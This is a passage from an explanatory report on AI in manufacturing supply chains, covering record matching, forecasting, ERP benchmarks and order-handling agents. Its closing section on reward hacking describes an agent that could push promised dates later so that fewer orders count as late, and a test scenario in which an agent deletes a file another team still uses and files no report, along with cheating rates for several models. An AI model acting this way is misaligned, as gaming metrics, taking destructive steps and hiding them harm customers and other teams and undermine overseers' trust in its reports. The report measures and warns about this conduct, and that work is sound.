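u = the chance that the field agrees when they refer to different things

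A low m means that true matches often disagree on a field, usually because the data is poor. A high u means that non-matching records often agree by coincidence. The odds of a match are multiplied by m/u when a field agrees and by (1 − m)/(1 − u) when it differs. These multipliers are called likelihood ratios. The table uses invented values for the bushing.

| Field | Result | m | u | Likelihood ratio |
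|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 |
| Voltage | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 |
| Supplier code | Differs | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.2105 |

Together the three ratios multiply to 180. If the ERP system has one correct entry for this bushing and 1,000 incorrect ones, the odds that any particular entry is correct start at 1 to 1,000. So:

odds after the comparison = (1 / 1,000) × 180 = 0.18

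probability of a match = 0.18 / (1 + 0.18) ≈ 15%

The comparison multiplied the odds of a match by 180, but the two records still probably describe different parts because there were so many candidates. If prices agree for 70% of true matches and 2% of non-matches, then finding that these two records' prices also agree multiplies the odds by 35 (70% / 2%). This raises the odds to 6.3 and the probability to 86%.

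Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, and here they aren't, because both descriptions already include the voltage. Dropping the separate voltage field would reduce the final probability from 86% to 40%. The ratios also give every agreement on a given field the same weight, however common the shared value. Binette and Steorts mention a medical database in which researchers counted 15,980 publications by a "J. Lee", so sharing that name is weak evidence that two publications have the same author. Agreement on a very common voltage is weak evidence for the same reason.

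Software can estimate m and u from records that people have already matched, as *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages* (2019) explains. A manufacturer that has never matched its files has no such records, so its first estimates may be poor.

### Why a person should check doubtful matches

Fellegi and Sunter's method sets two thresholds for matching pairs of records. Software accepts pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and treats those in between as indeterminate, according to *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016). A person can decide the indeterminate cases.

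The right thresholds depend on what mistakes cost. Suppose wrongly merging two bushings costs $5,000 on average, because somebody may order the wrong one. Missing a true match costs $500 in duplicated work, and a ten-minute check by someone who always gets it right costs $10. At an 86% probability of a match, merging the records automatically has an expected cost of about $685, and keeping them apart about $430. At 15%, keeping them apart has an expected cost of about $76. The check is much cheaper in both cases, and with these costs a person should review every pair between 2% and 99.8%.

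That range could easily include more pairs than anyone has time to check, so a company would probably start with the parts it buys most often. Each pair someone checks also gives the software another known match or non-match to use in estimating m and u.

Another reason for review is that the basic method judges each pair separately, a weakness that *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) describes. The planner's bushing could score 86% against two ERP entries, even though at most one is correct.

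### How well language models match records

A language model can compare two records without anyone estimating m and u. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a test on sanctions records, the strongest models reached F1 scores of 98% to 99%, compared with 91.3% for the rules already in use. Industrial parts are likely to be harder to match, because the descriptions of two different products may differ by only a single digit.

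The advantage disappeared in a test on 2,194 pairs of retail products. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a language model scored 94.8%, and a simple rule that counted shared words scored 95.0%. The model sometimes gave too little weight to an exact match. Adding examples and guidance about product codes to its instructions lowered its score to 91.4%.

The model and the rule often made different mistakes. Each made more than 100 errors, but they were both wrong on only 41 pairs. If a person had correctly settled the 131 pairs on which they disagreed, only those 41 errors would have remained.

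But both scores overstate how well matching would work on a manufacturer's records. The results imply that about half of the test pairs were true matches, compared with only about one in 1,000 in the bushing example. The model wrongly matched about one of the roughly 1,100 non-matching pairs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 non-matches for every match would get about one false match for each true one.

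*Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis, 2026) set a more realistic task, in which programs had to find likely candidates in whole product catalogues before matching them. The best F1 score was 87.2% on the same retail products, but only about 53% and 49% on two harder collections. On the first of these, the best systems found about 79% of the true matches, which implies that only about 40% of their proposed matches were right. The best results came from Gemma, a fairly small model, with no training on the task. Newer or larger models might do better, but a larger model won't necessarily, since Gemma beat GPT-5.

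Many of the errors started with the search for candidates. Searching by exact words misses a "PS5" when the other catalogue has "PlayStation 5". Searching by meaning finds it, but also brings up the PlayStation 4, because its description means nearly the same thing. Combining both searches generally found the most true matches. A fixed rule that rejects any pair with different voltages would be a sensible addition for bushings, provided the software has extracted the voltages correctly.

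Unfamiliar record layouts also make matching harder. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained matching models 1,215 times on nine datasets. Models that generated a written answer handled small, unfamiliar differences in layout better than models that produced only a score. Larger models sometimes did worse because they relied more on shortcuts in their training data. A manufacturer may therefore gain more from good examples from its own files than from a bigger model.

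### Storing conflicting dates and access rights

Once the software has matched the email, the spreadsheet and the ERP entry, it has three delivery dates for the same bushings. Merging them into one record requires a rule for choosing between them. "Trust the ERP system" would give 1 April. "Use the newest" would give 13 May, which is correct, but the rule would fail once the supplier's system sent an automatic reminder that still contained the original date. If the company hasn't decided which source is authoritative, the software can't calculate which date to use.

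It is safer to keep all three dates, each with its source, the time it arrived and a label for what it represents. The ERP date is an old promise, the email contains a new one, and the planner's date is an estimate. Binette and Steorts argue that later analysis should also account for uncertainty in the matching, so the software should store the 86% with the link between the two bushings.

Careless cleaning could even destroy knowledge. If the software "corrected" the planner's 15 April to agree with the ERP system, it would erase the only written trace of her view that this supplier runs two weeks late. Nobody has recorded whether she would also add two weeks to the new date of 13 May, so even if the software keeps her date, someone would have to ask her.

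Every stored value also needs access rights. The buyer's mailbox may include other suppliers' prices and personal messages. If the software connects through an administrator's account and copies everything into one store, a salesperson might receive an answer based on emails she has no right to open. Instructing the language model not to reveal restricted records is weak protection, so the software should exclude them before they reach the model.

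But copying each source's permissions would be too strict. The salesperson needs to know about 13 May even though she can't open the buyer's email. Someone at the company has to decide to let the sales team see extracted delivery dates while keeping the messages private.

### Answering questions

Once the records are gathered and matched, the salesperson can ask which orders are likely to miss their deadlines. A language model typically translates her question into SQL (the standard language for querying databases), runs the query and writes up the result.

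Older tests of this skill are a poor guide to how well a system will work on a manufacturer's data. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system based on GPT-4 scored 85.3% on Spider, a widely used test, but 55.9% on BIRD, which has larger and more realistic databases. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the gap shows how much scores depend on the data. Many of the tests' annotations are also wrong. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites annotation error rates of 52.8% for a version of BIRD and 62.8% for a version of Spider.

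Ma and colleagues interviewed six companies that were building AI agents for their own data, then wrote 104 questions containing the problems those companies described. Each question needs data from at least two databases, and some involve identifiers that don't match, such as "bid_123" in one and "bref_123" in another. The best agent was right 57% of the time, even though answers could include wrong information alongside the right answer and still count as correct. About 90% of wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code, and few came from choosing the wrong data.

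*DataSpace* (2026) tested agents on 410 tasks involving mixed collections of files and databases. The best accuracy was 66.3%, and combining tables was one of the main difficulties. Both tests are deliberately hard, and the newest models probably do better. Asking for the latest date on one order is much easier than most of these tasks. But a wrong list of late orders is hard to tell from a correct one, so the software should show the salesperson the records behind its answer.

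### A central copy or direct queries

Aerium's description suggests that it keeps a central copy of its customers' data. Software can instead leave the data where it is and query the original systems whenever someone asks a question. The answers are then as current as those systems, existing access rights can still apply, and there is no second store of sensitive data to protect. But the software has to choose the right systems and reconcile their records for every question.

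AI agents still have difficulty finding and combining data from several databases. *DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) tested them on 815 tasks, most of which required more than one database. Some required using a result from one database to search another. The best agent picked exactly the right databases 60.6% of the time. When agents also had to run the queries and combine them correctly, the best success rate was 17.0%, even with the chance to ask one clarifying question. Each task offered between 11 and 166 databases, so a manufacturer with one ERP system, a shared drive and some mailboxes would have fewer sources to choose from.

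With a central copy, the company can match its records once, have someone check the doubtful cases, and reuse the results for every question. A copy can also keep earlier versions of a record. When the buyer finally enters 13 May in the ERP system, the original date of 1 April may be lost, along with the evidence of how late this supplier runs. None of these tests compares a central copy with the original systems on the same questions, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

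The main weakness of a copy is that it goes out of date. If the software updates it only at night, the supplier's email of 2 March doesn't appear until 3 March. In the transformer example, switching suppliers on 2 March left only one day to spare, and waiting for a nightly update would use up that day.

For most manufacturers, it seems best to keep a central copy that is updated often and to check the original system directly before anyone relies on a figure that changes quickly, such as the stock on hand. The company would have to maintain its connections to the original systems anyway to update the copy.

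## Predicting demand, prices and delivery dates

A company with matched records can see what has already gone wrong, such as the six-week delay to the bushings. Predictions could give it earlier warning. BetaKit reports that Aerium uses "custom machine learning models", but Aerium hasn't said what they predict. The most likely candidates for a manufacturer are supplier delays, customer demand and material prices. Similar methods can flag unusual transactions.

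### Building a model of supplier delays

It is better for the model to predict how many days after the supplier's first promised date the parts will arrive than only whether the order will be late, because a delay of one day and a delay of six weeks call for different responses. The delay has to be measured from the first promised date. Otherwise, late orders whose dates the buyer later changed will be counted as on time in the data used to train the model.

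The inputs might include the supplier, the part, the size of the order, the time of year and the supplier's average delay over the past year. Each must be something the company would have known when making the prediction. The day the parts left the supplier's factory predicts their arrival very well, but the company doesn't know it when placing the order.

During training, software adjusts the model until its predictions fit past orders. One popular program, XGBoost, builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The company then tests the model on later orders, for example by training on deliveries up to 2024 and testing on those from 2025. If it mixed the years at random, the model could train on some orders delayed by a strike in June 2025 and be tested on others from the same month, which would make it look better at predicting future delays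 than it is. The company should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as the planner's allowance of two weeks, because a model that can't beat that rule isn't worth installing.

*A hybrid Graph-based Machine Learning Model for predicting Delivery Times* (2026) describes a project at FAE Technology, an Italian electronics manufacturer, where only 98 of 6,551 order records had valid tracking links from carriers. The researchers divided those 98 journeys into 441 usable stretches between two places and trained XGBoost on most of them, with inputs such as distance, traffic and weather. Its average error was 1.12 days per stretch, compared with 1.60 days for the historical average, though the small sample makes both figures uncertain. For whole deliveries, the researchers calculated ranges that should have contained the true date about 90% of the time. The ranges did so 81% of the time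 when measured in business days and 44% when measured in hours.

The estimates were less reliable before the supplier had dispatched the goods, when a manufacturer can do most about a delay. Records of the supplier's production might help. *Process-Aware Procurement Lead Time Prediction for Shipyard Delay Mitigation* (2026) used a log of every step in obtaining made-to-order pipe sections for ships, and its method predicted production, finishing and total procurement times better than the alternatives tested. A bushing supplier would have to agree to share such a log.

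The company also has to decide how likely a delay must be to trigger an alert. Suppose that in February, before the supplier's email, the model estimates the chance that the bushings will be late enough to cost $110,000 in penalties. Switching to the second supplier costs $20,000 and, if that supplier is certain to deliver on time, avoids the penalty. Switching is worthwhile if the chance is above 20,000 / 110,000, or about 18%. An alert set at 50% would miss many delays worth acting on. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 20% of the orders given a 20% chance of serious delay are seriously late.

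### How much stock to hold

For parts that a company keeps on the shelf, uncertainty about deliveries and demand determines the safety stock, the extra inventory it holds in case either goes badly. The usual formula is

safety stock = z × √(Lσ_D² + D²σ_L²)

D = average demand per week

σ_D = the standard deviation of weekly demand, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average

L = average lead time in weeks

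σ_L = the standard deviation of the lead time

z = the number of standard deviations of protection the company wants

A z of 1.645 gives a 95% chance of not running out before a new order arrives. The first term under the square root covers ordinary swings in demand while waiting for the order. The second covers variation in the length of that wait, since each extra week uses up another D units.

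Suppose a maker of small transformers uses an average of 20 standard bushings a week, with a standard deviation of 6, and waits an average of 8 weeks for new ones, with a standard deviation of 2 weeks.

| Case | Lσ_D² | D²σ_L² | Safety stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current uncertainty | 288 | 1,600 | 71 |
| Lead-time uncertainty halved | 288 | 400 | 43 |
| Demand uncertainty halved | 72 | 1,600 | 67 |

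This company would gain far more from predicting its supplier's delays than from forecasting its own demand. It should reorder when its stock falls to 231 bushings, which covers the 160 it expects to use in 8 weeks plus a reserve of 71.

A predictable delay matters much less. If the supplier is consistently two weeks later than promised, L rises to 10 weeks and the company has to reorder while it still has 40 more bushings in stock, but its safety stock rises by only about one bushing. Better predictions reduce σ_L only if the company uses them to time its orders.

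The formula assumes that demand in one week is independent of demand in the next, that the averages stay constant, and that lead times don't depend on demand. It also assumes that the company checks its stock continuously and that total demand during the wait follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Real lead times are often lopsided, because a supplier can easily be six weeks late but is rarely six weeks early. Eppen and Martin warned in *Determining Safety Stock in the Presence of Stochastic Lead Time and Demand* (1988) that the standard procedure could be very inaccurate.

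Chopra, Reinhardt and Dada (2003), in *The Effect of Lead Time Uncertainty On Safety Stocks*, give an example with lopsided lead times in which the formula gives 182 units for 95% protection, but the company needs 218. At 60% protection, the formula predicts that reducing the standard deviation of the lead time from 5 to 4 will cut the safety stock from 28 to 23, but the stock actually needed rises from 20 to 22. Chopra and colleagues argue that many companies operate at this lower level without realizing it. A company that orders in large batches can supply 97% to 99% of demand from stock even if its chance of getting through each wait without a shortage is only 50% to 70%.

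### Statistical, custom and pretrained models

A company can forecast demand with simple statistical methods that use only a product's own history. The simplest is a moving average. ARIMA, a standard family of methods, predicts each value from recent values and recent forecasting errors. A company can also train a machine-learning model on its own data. Newer models, pretrained on huge collections of other data, can forecast a new product's sales without further training. One of these, Google's TimesFM-3, was released in August 2026 and was trained on more than a trillion data points.

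The M5 competition of 2020, in which contestants forecast Walmart's sales, helped popularize decision-tree models trained across many products. It predates the current pretrained models, so its rankings are now mostly of historical interest. The table shows results from a small version of *fev-bench* (2025), a broad forecasting benchmark. The win rate is how often a model beat the others, and the skill score is how much it reduced error compared with repeating the previous season's values.

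| Model | Kind | Win rate | Skill score | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 90.3% | 51.1% | 1.2 |
| TFT | Trained for the task | 53.9% | 35.3% | 1,890 |
| AutoARIMA | Statistical | 46.0% | 31.4% | 95 |
| LightGBM | Trained for the task | 35.5% | 24.0% | 7.7 |

By September 2026, TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 led the full benchmark, according to both *t0* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tables of data with no special training in forecasting, came sixth. Such a model might also suit delay prediction, where each past order is a row in a table.

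Pretrained models can score misleadingly well on public benchmarks if they have already seen the test data. To avoid this, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 new series from known formulas. TimesFM-3 was the safest choice for forecasts over 12 steps. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method in any situation, while every statistical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one. On one kind of seasonal data, TimesFM-3's error was 42% lower than automatic ARIMA's with two years of monthly history, but ARIMA's was 21% to 24% lower with four years or more. On 101 real economic series from after the models' documented training data, there was no statistically clear difference.

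In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) studied how much of its own data a company needs to make training a model worthwhile. On 16 of 30 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the models trained on that dataset, however much data they had. On the rest, the amount needed to beat it ranged from 21 observations to more than 22,000. For seasonal data with fewer than 700 observations, they recommend starting with a pretrained model without adjusting it to the company's data, because one common adjustment method increased errors on short series by up to 52%. The pretrained models they tested were older than TimesFM-3. Jerome and Simon also averaged some large collections into a single series, which is probably smoother than one product's sales.

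A manufacturer with three years of weekly sales has only about 156 observations per product. So to predict demand, Aerium would probably do better to start with a pretrained model, and compare it with a moving average, than to train a new model for each customer. But it couldn't put the released version of TimesFM-3, Google's pretrained model, in its product, because the licence allows only non-commercial use.

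### Rare and irregular orders

Many industrial parts sell only a few times a year, which makes a good forecast hard to recognize. Suppose a spare bushing sells in three months out of ten, five at a time. Forecasting zero every month gives a total error of 15 units. Forecasting the true average of 1.5 a month gives an error of 1.5 in each of the seven months without sales and 3.5 in each of the other three, a total of 21. The zero forecast has the lower error, but a company that followed it would never stock the bushing.

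In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations of a similar pattern, always forecasting zero had the lowest average error, slightly lower than TimesFM-3's. When they judged the models on the whole range of possible demand, TimesFM-3 did no better than using the range of past sales. Croston's method, published in 1972, was designed for such products. It treats whether an order arrives separately from how large it is, as *fable.intermittent* (2026) explains. For the spare bushing, it would divide an average order of 5 by an average gap of 3.33 months, giving 1.5 a month.

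*Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) tested 38 methods on real spare parts with no demand in 70% of months. It then replayed 20,330 customer orders, counting an order as filled only if every item was in stock. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Error score (lower is better) | Orders filled | Stock held, relative to repeating last month's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
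| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small (pretrained) | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM (pretrained) | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Methods with lower errors generally filled fewer orders. Two specialist methods, Croston's method and ADIDA, tended to forecast too much, so the company held more stock. The comparison is a little unfair because every method used the same safety factor z. When Chin and colleagues chose the most cost-effective z for each method, the relationship weakened and was no longer statistically significant. But even with the largest safety factor they tried, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled only 57% to 63% of orders. On a sample of the M5 retail data, where months without sales were rare, more accurate methods did tend to give better service.

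Models trained on the parts operator's own data had mixed results. One version of LightGBM had an error score of 1.06, close to TimesFM's, while XGBoost scored 2.15. The ranking also depends on how the errors are averaged, and pooling them across parts put the pretrained models first. A manufacturer choosing software for spare parts should therefore ask for a test of each method on its own past orders, showing how much stock the method would have required, as well as an error score.

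### Material prices

F4's directory entry for Aerium mentions monitoring prices, which could just mean reporting changes that have already happened. Forecasting prices is harder. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting*, compared 17 methods on monthly American prices for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton. Pretrained models took the top five places. A simple "naive" forecast came sixth, ahead of every neural network trained only on these prices.

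The best pretrained model also had a lower average error than the US Department of Agriculture's forecasts for wheat (by 54.9%) and corn (by 18.5%), but the department's forecasts were better for cotton. The department's forecasts use futures prices, which traders agree on in advance for later delivery. These comparisons leave out the COVID period, when forecasting was presumably hardest, and the pretrained models' training data may have included some of the prices being forecast.

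Forecasting crop prices is an imperfect guide to forecasting the prices of the copper and steel in a transformer, because metals have no harvest. But copper does trade on futures markets, so a transformer maker can check whether a model predicts copper prices more accurately than futures prices do before buying the model.

### Unusual transactions

A model that predicts what a part should cost can also flag an invoice that is far from the prediction. But because most invoices are correct, most of the flagged ones may be correct too. Suppose a company receives 5,000 invoices a month, of which 10 contain a serious error, and the software flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. It will flag 9 bad invoices and about 50 good ones. Checking them at ten minutes each will take almost ten hours, and only 15% will be wrong. Checking the largest amounts first would make better use of that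 time. Simple rules, such as rejecting an invoice number that the company has already paid, can catch some errors without a model.

### Tariffs and new suppliers

All these models rely on the future resembling the past. Suppose a new 25% tariff raises the price of a part from $100 to $125. Three months later, the 12-month average is still only $106.25. A forecast that repeats the latest price adjusts at once, but in normal times it also overreacts to every temporary change. If customers order early to avoid the tariff, a demand model may project the rush forward as growth and recommend buying more just as sales fall.

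Ebrahim and colleagues simulated a sudden, permanent jump 70% of the way through each history. TimesFM-3 adapted slightly better than the statistical methods. The jump made the data look much more variable than it was, so the statistical methods' forecast ranges became too wide. Ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 97% or more, and a company using them would hold too much stock. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. But every model had at least seven observations from after the jump, which a company doesn't have in the first month of a tariff.

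A new supplier has no history at all. One solution is to start with the average for similar suppliers and give the new supplier's own record more weight as deliveries arrive. If similar suppliers are one week late on average, and the new one's first two deliveries are three weeks late, the company might count the general average as six deliveries:

expected delay = (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / (2 + 6) = 1.5 weeks

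The six is a judgement about how much suppliers differ, and a company with enough records can estimate it.

Software can also retrain the model when its recent errors are larger than those in the original test. But retraining only on completed orders leaves out the ones that are still late, so a supplier that has just begun to struggle will look better than it is. And when a buyer responds to an alert by switching suppliers, nobody finds out whether the original order would have been late. For a tariff that starts next month, there is no data yet to train on, so a buyer who has read the announcement should be able to enter the new price herself.

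## AI agents that watch orders and carry out tasks

Matched records and good forecasts save a manufacturer money only if someone acts on them. In the bushing example, the buyer had the supplier's email on 2 March but was too busy with other orders to deal with it. An AI agent could have done most of that work.

### From the supplier's email to the ERP system

An agent works in a loop. Software gives a language model a goal, the information collected so far and a list of tools for jobs such as looking up purchase orders and drafting emails. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's information, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model's output indicates the task is finished, when it reaches a step limit, or when it needs a person's approval.

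With the late bushings, the agent might take eight steps:

1. It reads the email and picks out the order number and the six-week delay.
2. It finds the purchase order and the customer order that depends on it, and calculates that the bushings will arrive on 13 May and the transformer on 22 July.
3. It checks whether the company has suitable bushings in stock, or on order for a less urgent job.
4. It drafts a message asking the supplier whether the bushings could come sooner.
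5. It proposes 13 May as the new date and sets out the alternatives: wait and pay $110,000 in penalties, or pay the second supplier an extra $20,000.
6. It asks the buyer to approve the message and choose an alternative.
7. It enters the buyer's decision in the ERP system.
8. It logs the old date, the new one, the email behind the change and the name of the person who approved it.

The agent only reads in the first three steps. It makes recommendations in steps 4 and 5, and nothing changes until the buyer agrees. It acts on the company's purchase orders only in step 7. A company can permit reading, recommending and acting separately, for example by giving the agent a login that can view purchase orders but not edit them. But if the buyer approves every proposal without looking at it, the agent is in effect acting alone.

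Some actions are much easier to undo than others. The buyer can restore an old date from the log but can't unsend an email. Cancelling the first supplier's order is riskier still, because the company could end up with no bushings if the second supplier hasn't confirmed. The software should require that confirmation before the agent can cancel.

The ERP system will catch only some of an agent's mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) points out that ERP software has some built-in validation rules but leaves most business logic to the agent. The software would probably reject a delivery date of 31 April, but it would accept a valid date that the agent got by counting six weeks from the wrong day.

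### How small errors add up

The task succeeds only if every step does. If each of n steps has a probability p of being right, and errors are independent, then

chance that the whole task is right = pⁿ

An agent carrying out an eight-step task will get the whole task right 92% of the time if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 66% of the time if it gets each step right 95% of the time. To get the whole task right 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.87% of the time.

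Real errors aren't independent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They ran each question six times and estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and had a 92.4% chance of getting all 16 right. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 91.2% and 63.0%.

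If errors had been independent and evenly spread, those chances would have been about 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra (0.978¹⁶) and 23% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. The pⁿ formula may therefore underestimate a strong model's chances on routine work. But if a model makes the same mistake every time, running it twice and comparing the answers won't reveal it.

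The errors were also hard to predict. When one of the 12 best models missed any question in a group of four, it usually missed only one. An agent that correctly reads delay notices from three suppliers may still misread a similar one from a fourth, so a manufacturer should test it on real emails from many suppliers.

The scores probably understate how well these models would handle order emails. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On text-only groups, the nine best models had an 83% to 97% chance of getting all 16 questions right. But the models ran at high reasoning effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra's overall chance fell by at least 18 percentage points at low effort. A vendor might choose low effort to save money, so the customer should test the setting it will get.

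### When a person should approve an action

Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, a mistake would cost C, and a review costs r. Without a review, the company expects to lose p × C on each action. With a reviewer who catches every mistake, it pays r instead. It should therefore review the action if

p × C > r

If an agent makes mistakes 1% of the time and each review costs $10, a review is worth its cost only when a mistake would cost more than $1,000. An action that could waste $20,000 has an expected loss of $200, so it should be reviewed, but one that could waste $500 has an expected loss of only $5.

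Reviewers miss things too, especially after approving dozens of correct proposals in a row. If a reviewer catches only half the mistakes, a review is worth half as much, and the break-even point rises to $2,000.

The company also has to know p, and a short trial won't establish it. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without an error. The company should also measure p on the kind of action the agent will take, because an agent that updates dates reliably may be poor at choosing suppliers.

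The rule treats each action separately, which is a problem when errors repeat. If a supplier changes the layout of its emails, an agent could make the same $500 mistake on 200 orders and cost the company $100,000. Spot checks and a daily limit on unreviewed changes would reduce this risk.

Reviews also take time. In the bushing example, the company pays $5,000 in penalties for each day after 3 March that it waits to switch suppliers. A review that prevents a 1% chance of wasting $20,000 is worth only $200, so if the buyer is away for a day, letting the agent order without approval would cost less on average than waiting. Sending the request to a second person after an hour or two would be better than either.

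### Tests on purchasing and ERP tasks

In *Anchor*, Rana and Ivanov (2026) tested agents on work much like a buyer's. Their benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a widely used open-source ERP system, and draws on interviews with ten experienced ERP practitioners. In a typical task, the agent must fill several customers' orders from stock, suppliers or the factory as cheaply as possible, while meeting deadlines and suppliers' minimum quantities. Some rules appear only in notes within the ERP records. The grading compared the final ERP records with the best possible result for each task, as calculated by an optimization program.

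The agents followed every rule in 25.9% of attempts and found the best plan in 17.4%. When they did follow the rules, their plans averaged 93.4 out of 100 for how close they came to the best one. Most failures therefore came from breaking an explicit rule rather than choosing a slightly expensive plan. This is fairly good news for manufacturers, because ordinary software can check many explicit rules, such as a minimum order quantity, before an action goes through.

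Agents did much better when they wrote code to exchange data with Odoo than when they used its screens as a person would. The table gives results for two of the models.

| | Code | Web browser tool | Screenshots and mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 60.7% | 44.3% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7: cost per task | $5.37 | $76.88 | $32.71 |
| GPT-5.5: cost per task | $5.28 | $17.65 | $16.25 |

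A manufacturer whose old ERP system has no API could therefore face higher costs and more errors.

These models date from the spring of 2026, and the overall averages include weaker open-weight models, so current agents would probably score higher. But a company can't always give an agent five attempts at placing an order, and even with five, agents using code solved only 22.3% of the hard tasks, compared with 70.5% of the easy ones. Rana and Ivanov also note that their instructions are more explicit than many real requests, and that the tasks leave out negotiation and unwritten judgement. Handling the late bushings is simpler than most of these tasks, but it could require negotiation if the buyer has to persuade the supplier to hurry, or unwritten judgement if the planner doubts the new date.

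Benchmark scores can mislead in other ways. Rana and Ivanov cite an older test of airline customer service in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. A separate benchmark with a similar name, *ERPBench* (2026), links decisions about prices, production, purchasing, stock and finance in a simulated market. Its scoring accounts for whether the simulator had to repair an agent's action. Manufacturers should record such repairs too, because an agent looks more reliable than it is if other software corrects its orders unnoticed.

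### Agents playing the beer game

Agents that place orders every week can also make the bullwhip effect worse. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, tested this by having four AI agents play the beer game as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each agent decided how much to order from the next company up the chain. Shipments typically took two weeks. As in the human game, only the retailer saw what customers bought. Each company paid for the stock it held and for orders it couldn't fill. The game lasted 25 weeks, and customers bought 4 units a week at first, then 8 a week until the end.

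The comparison group was more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 cohorts. With no special preparation, agents running GPT-5 mini had total costs 33% below the students', and those running Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, had costs 77% below. After adjustments such as spending limits and shared data, the best agents' costs were up to 80% lower.

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages do not show. The table shows results from 30 identical games, with variation expressed as the standard deviation divided by the average.

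| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B with extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Customer demand was the same in every game, so the differences came from the agents. These differences grew over time, were larger for the factory than for the retailer, and persisted even when Long and colleagues held demand at 4 units every week.

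Asking the model for 10 or even 100 answers and taking the most common one didn't help. Long and colleagues attribute this to poor ordering habits, such as overreacting to shortages and neglecting goods already on the way. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) also reports that ordering agents, like human players, fail to count everything they have already ordered. Such an agent might order bushings from the second supplier without accounting for the first set, which is still coming.

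The spending limit in the table, which capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand, reduced Qwen's average cost by 22%. A budget limit in another of the paper's experiments reduced it by only 3%, so the size of the saving is uncertain. The extra training worked best when all four agents learned from one another's results. Training each agent separately on its own company's costs gave worse results than no training, which is discouraging for a manufacturer that can't see its suppliers' costs.

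Giving the agents more information didn't always help. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week reduced GPT-5 mini's costs by about 18%. But when the agents also got five weeks of history and an analysis of it, the more advanced models did worse than with the current week's figure alone. An agent may work better with only the facts it needs for its task, though Trotman's "full picture" may be useful to a manager.

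The differences between runs are a good reason not to let a language model choose routine order quantities, even though the game is far simpler than a real supply chain and the models are no longer the newest. A standard reorder formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and the agent can handle the emails and exceptions.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also reach its target in a way that defeats the purpose. If a manager asks it to reduce the number of late orders, it could change the promised dates in the ERP system to later ones. Fewer orders would then count as late, but customers would wait just as long.

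AI developers call this reward hacking. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often it happens. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios, each repeated five times. In one, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

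The next table shows cheating rates alongside Kelly and colleagues' consistency results. The rates for the two Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the tracker, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Chance of 16 correct answers | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 0.8% |
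| GPT-6.2 Sol | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.0% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.8% | 62.8% |

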